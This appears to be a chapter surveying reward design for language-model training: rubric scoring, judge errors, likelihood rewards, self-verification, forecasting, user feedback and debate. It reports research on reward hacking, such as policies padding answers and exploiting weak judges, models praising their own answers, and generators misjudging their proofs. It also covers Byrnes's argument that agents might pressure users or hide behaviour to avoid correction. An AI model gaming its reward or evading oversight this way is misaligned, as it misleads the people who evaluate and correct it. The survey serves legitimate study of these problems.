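$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{w_j > 0} w_j}$$

The denominator is the highest total an answer could earn, so the best possible score is 1.

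In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) work through an answer from their company's medical assistant. A doctor reports that a patient with haemophilia has a large joint bleed and blood pressure that is still falling after treatment with clotting factor.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
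| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. If the assistant had opened by telling the doctor to call for help, an otherwise identical answer would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68. With that advice in the last paragraph, it would have scored 0.28. The weights show the rubric's priorities, and anyone who disagrees with those priorities can change the weights.

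Scoring rules differ in how they treat totals below zero. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative score to zero. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the score for a single conversation can stay negative. *InclusionMed* (2026) uses a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, which limits only the final average. If every negative total becomes zero during training, an answer with −3 points and one with −10 earn the same reward, so GRPO does not favour the better answer.

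Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid negative totals by awarding points for each fault that an answer avoids:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_j > 0} w_j z_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} |w_j|\,(1 - z_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

Under this formula, the haemophilia answer gets 7 of 35 points, or 0.2. For any one question, the reward is HealthBench's unadjusted score on a different scale, so GRPO would compute the same advantages from either.

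If a rubric has a single criterion worth one point, such as "the final answer is 408", both formulas reduce to an ordinary answer match. Rubrics can also supplement an answer match. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes how they are used in mathematics to penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is correct.

### What rubrics add to training

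Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI tested rubrics as a training reward in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions, averaging seven or eight criteria each. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the simplest baseline, the judge marked each answer from 1 to 10 with no further guidance. The model trained with the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than that baseline on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

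GPT-4o-mini graded both the training rollouts and the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% gain could be specific to that judge. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy because that benchmark has an answer key. In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10, which worked better than a sum with fixed weights. But a single mark makes the rubric less transparent, because the developer can't see which criteria produced it.

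In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others. This time they also varied what the judge could see.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitate expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge sees only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge sees a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
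| Judge sees a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge sees the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric that a model wrote without a reference did little better than the reference alone, so much of a rubric's benefit seems to come from the expertise used to write it. The physicians' rubrics did about as well as the best generated ones. Set-ups that appear similar scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another, so a difference of about one point may be due to chance.

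Rubrics helped small judges most. When judges of different sizes marked answers without a rubric, the policies trained on their marks scored between 22.0% and 25.4%. With a rubric, the range was 25.0% to 27.9%, with the largest gain for the smallest judge. A good rubric can therefore make up for some of the ability lost by using a cheaper judge.

### Choosing the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues got worse results with generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise, than with rubrics written for each question. A generic list takes less work because it can be reused for every question, but it can't specify that a response to a doctor with a bleeding patient should mention emergency help in the first two sentences.

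Motwani and colleagues found that a general list of criteria can work if the trainer introduces it gradually. They wrote 13 criteria for medical answers, including factual correctness and recognition of urgency. Training Qwen3-4B with a fixed rubric from the start improved its HealthBench score by 8.3%, while question-specific rubrics improved it by 13.5%. Adding the 13 criteria one at a time, and comparing answers in pairs, improved it by 14.6%. But they drew the list partly from HealthBench's own rubrics, so it suited the test unusually well.

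Generated criteria can also copy mistakes from the question. One question in Gunjal's science data is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The generated rubric gives four points for explaining the effect of immulcifiers and none for noticing that the word doesn't exist. A policy trained on this question therefore gets more reward for answering as if the word were real than for pointing out the error.

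Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, go further and write new criteria for each pair of answers. A model judge first identifies how the two answers differ. It then writes weighted criteria about those differences, following a general guideline that people can edit. For each criterion it gives a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to +2 (much better), and a program computes the weighted average:

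$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a judge compares two stories on pacing, dialogue and originality, weighted 3, 2 and 1. If the first story has slightly better pacing (+1), much worse dialogue (−2) and much more originality (+2), its score is (3 − 4 + 2)/6, or about +0.17, so it wins narrowly.

Comparing every pair of 16 rollouts would take 120 comparisons. Jia and colleagues pick one rollout at random and compare the others with it, which takes 15. Short programs separately check requirements that are either met or not, such as a word limit, and a failed check can disqualify a response.

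With this design, the judge doesn't have to decide whether a story deserves a 6 or a 7. It can miss faults that both answers share, but under absolute scoring, GRPO also learns nothing from a fault that every rollout shares. A greater concern is that each comparison may use different criteria, so two rollouts with the same score against the same opponent may have received it for unrelated reasons. Jia and colleagues report the best results on four reward-model benchmarks, along with gains in the policies they trained. The policy gains matter more because benchmark scores had predicted training success poorly in other studies.

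### Fooling the judge

A policy can gain points on a rubric without giving better answers, either because the judge applies a criterion wrongly or because the rubric rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, measured these problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three larger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Because the answers and rubrics were the same, any difference in score came from the judging.

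Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase under the weak judge in medicine, so the problem was not limited to one small model.

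Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, followed a similar pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and finished at 31.6%.

Across all four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. They used language models to sort the cases by what the judge had overlooked:

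- **Incomplete answers (36.0%).** A criterion asks for both a drug and a follow-up test, and the judge gives credit for the drug alone.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The answer never makes the required point, but the judge infers it from the context.
- **Loose matches (29.4%).** The answer covers the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific claim in the criterion.

The examples are illustrative. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the different types occurred in nearly the same proportions. A developer could prevent some of them by splitting compound criteria into separate ones, though each extra criterion adds a verdict the judge could get wrong.

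The panel's members agreed with medical experts about as closely as the strong training judge did. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, they scored 79.7 to 80.9, while the strong judge scored 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. When the strong judge disagreed with the panel, some of its apparent errors may therefore have been correct verdicts.

Running three large models throughout training also takes a lot of compute, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and calculated how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to answer as though it had read the rubric. In every run, the measure correlated at 0.91 or higher with the panel's scores. Under the weak judge, it stopped improving partway through training, while the judge's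 scores kept rising.

In the same test, before any training, the policy earned about 75% of the available points on medical questions when it could read the rubric and 25% when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised its score without the rubric above 38%. The policy could already satisfy most of the criteria but didn't know which ones would count. Training on rubrics may therefore partly teach it to anticipate what graders look for, which could mean learning sound medical priorities or just learning how to score well.

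### Meeting the criteria with worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for flaws in the rubrics themselves by having the panel compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

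| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics encouraged longer answers because 90.2% of their weight went to things an answer should include and only 8.6% to errors or other things it should avoid. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than foreseeing every way it could be wrong or tedious. The longer answers contained more false claims. But among answers to the same question, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to have more false claims without having a higher proportion of them, so the extra errors seem to come mostly from saying more.

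The panel's preference for the original model depends partly on the judges' instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medicine, but judges with different instructions might have penalised length less. No doctors or patients took part in the comparison. On HealthBench's questions, where the answers grew less, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

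A better judge can't correct a flawed rubric. If $R_{\text{judge}}$ is the score from the training judge, $R_{\text{rubric}}$ the score from an infallible judge with the same rubric, and $Q$ the answer's true quality, then

$$R_{\text{judge}} - Q = (R_{\text{judge}} - R_{\text{rubric}}) + (R_{\text{rubric}} - Q)$$

A better judge applies the rubric more accurately but doesn't fix flaws in the rubric itself. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine required facts and one point for making no false statements. If a longer version of an accurate answer adds two required facts and three false statements, it gains two points and loses one, because only the first false statement lowers the score. Even a judge that made no mistakes would give the worse answer a higher score.

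In practice both problems occur together, so a better judge still helps. In medicine, GPT-5.4's overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

### The generation-verification gap

Motwani and colleagues tried to improve a model's fiction without human labels or a stronger judge. They relied on the idea that recognising a good story is easier than writing one, even for the same model. They define $G$ as the average quality of a single output, and $V_N$ as the average quality of the output that the model itself selects from $N$ attempts. The *generation-verification gap* is $V_N - G$, and a model has one if it is positive for some $N$.

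To test for a gap, they had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters write $N$ stories per prompt, compare every pair and select the story with the most wins. As judged by GPT-5.2, the selected stories beat single attempts more than half the time, even at $N = 2$. The advantage grew with $N$ and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model.

This is an undemanding definition. At $N = 2$, the gap is

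$$V_2 - G = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta|\,(q - \tfrac{1}{2})\,\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality between the two outputs and $q$ is the probability that the model selects the better one. If the outputs always differ by 0.2 and the model picks correctly 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Any model that chooses better than chance on pairs like these has a gap. A positive result therefore shows that there is some useful signal, but not that the signal is strong.

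The formula also shows how a complex reward differs from a simple one. With a perfect checker, $q$ is always 1, so the gap disappears only when the outputs no longer differ in quality. With a model judge, the gap can also disappear because the judge can no longer tell the outputs apart, and it can become negative if the policy learns to write stories that the judge overrates. Motwani and colleagues prove that a positive gap leads to improvement under an idealised, very small training update, but practical training has no such guarantee.

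### Adding criteria one at a time

Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, is designed to keep the gap positive by changing the judge's criteria during training. A frozen copy of the starting model compares each of eight rollouts with the other seven on one criterion, and a rollout's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The first criterion is whether the story follows the prompt. Every 100 steps the trainer adds another, such as plot coherence, believable characters or emotional effect, until there are 13. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally.

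Motwani and colleagues chose the 100-step interval based on an experiment that trained policies on one criterion at a time. The policies kept getting better at their criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100 and then declined. Changing the target at that point is meant to keep the early gains and avoid the over-optimisation that follows.

The table separates the effect of the curriculum from that of pairwise comparison. All the policies start from Qwen3-4B, and GPT-5.2 judged the results. The first two columns show how often each policy's stories beat the original model's. The third shows each policy's score out of 100 on a test of writing stories with required elements. The original model scored 77.0 on this test.

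| Training reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | LechMazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, all criteria from the start | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.3 |
| Separate scores, random criteria dropped | 65.7% | 55.4% | 80.9 |
| Separate scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 61.4% | 79.6 |
| Pairwise comparison, all criteria from the start | 69.6% | 68.2% | 82.0 |
| Pairwise comparison, criteria added gradually | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |

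On fiction, most of the improvement in win rates came from comparing stories in pairs. The curriculum added a little on two tests and did slightly worse on the third. On medical answers, most of the improvement came from the curriculum with separate scores, which raised HealthBench results by 13.4%, close to the full method's 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria are easier to check, so a judge can score an answer reliably without comparing it to another. On FictionBench, random orders of the criteria worked at least as well as the planned one, which suggests that changing the target matters more than progressing from basic to advanced skills.

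The full method kept improving past 1,000 steps, whereas the separate-score baseline levelled off within a few hundred. The full method's stories also stayed more varied and became less repetitive. The baseline's stories repeated phrases more than the original model's did, and some contained stray non-English text.

However, a thousand steps is a short run by the standards of simple-reward training. The listed batch size implies one prompt and eight rollouts per step, or about 10,400 rollouts, compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The rubric also gained its last criterion at step 1,200 and training ended at step 1,300, so the experiment doesn't show what happens once the rubric stops changing. The judging also takes a lot of compute, because comparing eight rollouts in pairs on 13 criteria requires 364 verdicts per prompt, while scoring each rollout once requires eight. Motwani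 and colleagues expect that tournaments could reduce the number of verdicts for larger groups.

Three professionals with creative writing experience each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the original, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. They did not compare the method with ordinary rubric training, so the evidence that it does better comes entirely from model judges, and those judges did not always agree. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of pairs but gave them a slightly lower average score than the original's, 40.0 against 40.8.

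### Making a rubric harder to exploit

*Rubric dropout*, the second row of the table, is a simpler way to vary the target. The trainer leaves out randomly chosen criteria, so the policy can't rely on the same ones every time. This raised the win rate on FictionBench but lowered it on Creative Writing v3, so its value is uncertain. In theory, too, there is reason to expect little from it. If the reward is a plain average of the verdicts and each criterion is equally likely to be dropped, the policy's average reward over many steps is the same as with the full rubric. Dropout then adds noise, but an answer that exploits the full rubric still scores higher on average.

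A more direct way to make the reward robust is to penalise known exploits. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, an earlier team found that policies wrote long, favourable assessments of their own answers to get higher scores from the judge, and proposed extra criteria to stop this. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to criteria about errors, but have not tested the idea. Gunjal's experiments provide limited but discouraging evidence, since removing the criteria about common mistakes left the HealthBench score at 37.2%. Language models had written those criteria, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that predicting a policy's mistakes takes human expertise. Heavy penalties would also have a drawback, because a policy can avoid most errors by saying very little.

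A developer could also require two judges to agree before awarding a point, as in worst-case optimisation. But the weak and strong judges in Mahmoud's study failed in similar ways, so a second judge may often accept the same bad answer.

None of these safeguards covers a quality that nobody thought to list. Motwani's 13 criteria for fiction include pacing, dialogue and originality, but not whether a model reuses the same few character names in every story. A reader would notice the repetition after ten stories. A judge that compares two stories for the same prompt at a time might never detect it. Someone has to read a large sample of the outputs, recognise the pattern and write a new criterion. The policies in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and most had 4 or 7 billion, so it is unknown how often people would have to do this for a much more capable model.

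## Finding checkable substitutes and helping judges

A policy can learn to fool a judge even when the judge uses a rubric. A developer can try to avoid this by replacing the judge's verdict with something a program can compute, or by helping the judge evaluate more accurately.

### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Many questions outside mathematics have a known answer that a short program can't match reliably, because there are several ways to word it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, avoid the matching problem with a method called VeriFree. The policy writes only its reasoning. The trainer then adds the reference answer, and the reward is the probability that the policy gives to that answer:

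$$R(z) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ the reasoning and $y^*$ the reference answer. If only one string counts as correct, this is the average reward an exact-match checker would give to answers sampled after the same reasoning.

Using the average removes the randomness of sampling a single answer. Suppose one line of reasoning leads to the right answer 60% of the time and another 20% of the time. A checker that grades one sampled answer from each will rank them correctly 48% of the time, tie them 44% of the time and reverse them 8% of the time. VeriFree scores them 0.6 and 0.2 every time.

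Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from a range of subjects. For comparison, they trained the same models with a verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that judged whether an answer matched the reference. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

| Policy size | Before training | Model verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
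| 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

VeriFree did about as well as the verifier without needing a second model. But the verifier was small, and its reward included a penalty on answer length, so a stronger verifier might have outperformed VeriFree.

VeriFree gives too little credit to correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. If the reference is 8/5, reasoning that leads the policy to write 1.6 earns a low reward. *Checking the Checkers* describes this as exchanging a model verifier's false positives for the false negatives of exact matching. *RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the reference's tokens instead of multiplying them, so one unlikely token lowers the reward less. Token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 multiply to 0.008 but average 0.60. On general questions, RLPR's reward separated right from wrong answers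 with a score of about 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.69 for a model verifier and 0.61 for a rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) instead uses the likelihood that the policy would give the reference answer after giving its own, which should be high if the two mean the same thing.

### Longer answers

Zhou and colleagues trained only on answers of fewer than seven tokens. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability. If a policy gives each token of a 200-token reference a probability of 0.9, the whole reference has a probability of about 0.7 billionths. Better reasoning that raises each token's probability to 0.91 makes the reference nine times as likely, but raises the reward by only about 6 billionths. VeriFree doesn't divide by the rewards' standard deviation, so the policy learns almost nothing from this improvement.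 The logarithm of the probability rises from −21.1 to −18.9, an increase easily large enough to learn from.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards on short maths answers and long texts. On short answers, all of them gave about the same accuracy as ordinary answer checking. The next table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on long mathematical proofs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the reference proofs, so lower is better.

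| Training | Perplexity | Length of reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 |
| Probability of the reference (VeriFree) | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average token probability | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability of the reference | 3.04 | 9 |
| Imitation of the reference, without reasoning | 3.04 | 5 |

The log-probability reward worked only as well as imitation, and the policy almost stopped reasoning. Penalising short reasoning kept the reasoning long but made the predictions worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that an earlier team beat imitation on long answers with about ten times as much training, so the method may just need far more computation.

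A low perplexity also doesn't show that the policy's own proofs are correct. The reward measures how well the reasoning predicts one reference text, which captures most of the goal for a maths answer but little of it for a short story. If the policy planned a better story than the reference, the plan would make the reference less likely and so earn a low reward.

### Training a model to check its own work

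In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge their own answers. The model first attempts maths problems, and a rule-based checker labels each attempt as right or wrong. The model then receives a problem with one of its own solutions and earns a reward if its verdict matches the label. Each training batch contains equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the model can't do well by always giving the same verdict.

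The table compares models trained only to solve problems with models trained only to check solutions. The last two columns show how accurately each judged another model's solutions.

| Model size | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to check | Checking, after training to solve | Checking, after training to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
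| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models on checking improved their solving about as much as training them on solving did. After training on checking, the 7-billion-parameter model needed only a quarter as many tokens per problem. Alternating between the two worked best for that model, with an average of 40.3%. Chen and colleagues emphasise that learning to solve did little for checking. That is clear for the two smaller models, but the largest became almost as good at checking when trained on solving as when trained on checking.

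The labels still came from an answer key, so the method makes better use of a simple reward but doesn't create one where none exists. Like any check that matches answers, it also doesn't score the reasoning.

A proof has no final answer to match, so in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek-AI built a verifier that reads the argument. They started with 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier learned to list each proof's flaws and predict the mathematicians' score. It then supplied the reward for a second model, the generator, which wrote new proofs.

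When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore trained it to write a proof and an honest self-assessment, with the reward

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

The second term is high when the generator's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the reasons it gives are sound. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the generator scores it accurately and gives good reasons, but nothing if the generator scores it as perfect. Only a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the best strategy is to find and fix flaws before finishing.

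According to expert graders, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. To get these results, the model started with 64 proofs for each problem, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues report no comparison with the same model trained without the verifier, so it is unclear how much the verifier contributed.

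This verifier assesses the quality of reasoning, which comparing final answers misses. It still doesn't score whether a theorem was worth proving or whether the proof helps a reader understand why the theorem is true.

### Forecasts that resolve

A forecast is hard to judge when someone makes it and easy to judge once the event has happened or failed to happen. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The model saw news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability $p$. Its reward was the negative Brier score:

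$$R = -(p - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. If the event's true chance is $q$, the average reward is $-(p-q)^2 - q(1-q)$, which is highest when $p = q$. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% averages −0.21 and a forecast of 100% averages −0.30, so exaggeration doesn't pay.

Standard GRPO can teach a policy to be overconfident even when the reward is designed to prevent it. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and a group contains one forecast of 90% and one of 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 100% forecast scores worse by 0.19, so its average score is lower. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the better forecast an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1 in both cases. The updates are then all the same size, and nine in ten favour the 100% forecast.

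Turtel and colleagues saw this in practice. Before they added other safeguards, 39.3% of the GRPO-trained model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when they left out the division. Their best system used a different algorithm and combined seven forecasts per question. On 1,265 later questions, its average squared error was 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Polymarket's own prices did considerably better, at 0.151. (Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generated another 100,000 questions for the best system's training.)

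Nobody had to wait for these outcomes, because the events were already over. A trainer can use past events in this way because a forecast doesn't change what it predicts. Advice changes what happens next, so old records don't show how different advice would have turned out. Training on past events also requires keeping later information from the model, and Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that resolved questions may already appear in its earlier training data.

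A developer can also generate questions automatically, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did from daily news in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They report that their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial ones. But the reward covers only questions that resolve clearly, and it doesn't score the reasons behind a forecast. An accurate probability of a recession gives a government only part of what it needs to know to prevent one.

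### What users do

Developers of a popular product can collect feedback at almost no extra cost when users continue a conversation or press a thumbs-up button. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat system whose developers trained models to predict both signals. The predictions largely agreed with the team's ordinary reward model about which policies were better, but the team still concluded that the signals were unsuitable as a direct reward.

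Users often gave no thumbs-up when the system asked a clarifying question, then gave one to the final answer, so a policy trained on this signal would learn to write long answers instead of asking what the user meant. Users also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the signal rewarded flattery. The share of positive ratings differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict ratings from the activity without assessing the reply. The reward models also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation. The team kept the signals only as one of several scores for choosing among sampled replies.

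Behaviour is a better reward when the developer's goal is the behaviour itself. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares in live tests two ways of training a video recommendation system. Training on users' feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, while training on a reward model's scores raised it by 0.54%. Watch time is close to what the system was trained to increase, though, so the test can't show whether people were glad to have spent the extra time, which is a part of the goal that behaviour doesn't measure.

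### Rewards from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton want rewards from the outside world to become the main source of learning. They object to what they call human prejudgement, where an expert scores an action without seeing its consequences. A policy trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. They would rather score a cake recipe by asking someone who has eaten the cake, and a proposed material by measuring its strength.

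A single measurement rarely captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that chooses and combines measurements. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the combination. A little human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning from automatic measurements. The proposal is a sketch, and Silver and Sutton report no experiments.

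AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a sufficiently capable agent could exploit all of these measurements. It could raise a step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or improve a Spanish exam result by bribing the examiner. Adjusting how the measurements are combined doesn't help if every available combination rewards something harmful. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't help either, because the agent could pressure the user into giving good ratings.

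Developers currently fix such problems by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward. Byrnes accepts that this works and expects it to keep working for a while, but he thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its behaviour. One remedy he considers is to reward only short-term results, but this gives up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton most want.

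His argument is about agents much more capable than the ones in the experiments above, and neither it nor the proposal has been tested directly. It shows that the proposal, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for repeatedly updated proxies, depends on people noticing problems and correcting them in time. Measured outcomes could still be useful rewards for current systems.

### Pointing out flaws

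Some work has no good substitute measure, so a person or model has to judge it. Suppose a judge has an hour to assess a 100-page report that concludes that a new reading programme raises children's test scores. A table on page 83 shows that the schools in the programme also reduced their class sizes that year, which could explain the improvement. A judge who reads the summary and skims the rest will probably miss it.

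A *critique model* reads the whole report first and lists possible flaws, with page numbers. The judge turns to page 83, confirms the problem in a few minutes and lowers the score. The method assumes that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. It works less well when the report leaves out the information needed to confirm the flaw. For example, if the researchers never recorded class sizes, the critique model can only raise a suspicion, and checking it could take weeks.

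A developer can train the critique model by rewarding it for flaws that the judge confirms. Shao and colleagues realised that rewarding their proof verifier only for the right overall score wasn't enough, because it could earn full reward by scoring a bad proof correctly while inventing the reasons. They had mathematicians grade the verifier's written analyses and trained a *meta-verifier* on those grades. The verifier then earned its reward only if the flaws it listed were real and justified the score. The average quality of its analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier predicted the experts' scores no more accurately than before, so only its explanations became more trustworthy.

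Trustworthy explanations become valuable when many critiques are available. Suppose each critique has a 20% chance of finding a subtle flaw and a 5% chance of inventing one. With 64 independent critiques, at least one will almost certainly find the real flaw, but there is a 96% chance that at least one will invent a flaw. The judge needs a way to tell real flaws from invented ones. Shao and colleagues had the meta-verifier vote on each reported flaw and kept only the analyses that a majority of votes supported. If no reported flaw survived, they labelled the proof correct. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling completely. They say the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure.

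This is good evidence that critiques can support training, at least for proofs. One fatal error makes a proof invalid, so finding it is enough to reject the proof. A research report can have a dozen real flaws and still be valuable, so a judge who sees only a list of flaws may judge it too harshly.

### Debate

Critiques can mislead, so a judge may also want to hear the other side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two copies of a model to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The winner gets the reward, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. For the reading report, a debate might go as follows:

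1. The first debater claims that the programme raised test scores.
2. The second replies that the same schools cut their class sizes, according to page 83.
3. The first points to page 90, where the researchers compare only schools with equal class sizes and still find an improvement.
4. The second answers that this comparison includes just four schools.
5. The judge reads page 90, counts the schools and decides who won.

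The judge has checked one page, but the debaters' choices make that page informative. If page 83 had been harmless, the first debater could have said so, and the second would have wasted a turn. Irving and colleagues compare this with results in complexity theory. A judge with limited time can settle problems in a class called NP by reading a single argument. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that mathematicians believe is much larger.

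The method assumes that honest arguments win when both sides argue as well as possible. This could fail if a dishonest debater builds a long argument that must contain an error, but neither side can find it. It could also fail if judges prefer confident speakers. More training would then make debaters more persuasive without making verdicts more accurate.

In the original paper's experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them, each arguing for a different digit.

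In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%, and model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. Selecting more persuasive arguments made the judges more accurate, which supports the assumption about honesty. But these judges started without the text, so any quotation from it would help them. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found that debate beat unaided judging when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed on other tasks, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. The judge of a research report has access to all 100 pages but lacks the time and expertise to check them,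 so the larger gains may not carry over.

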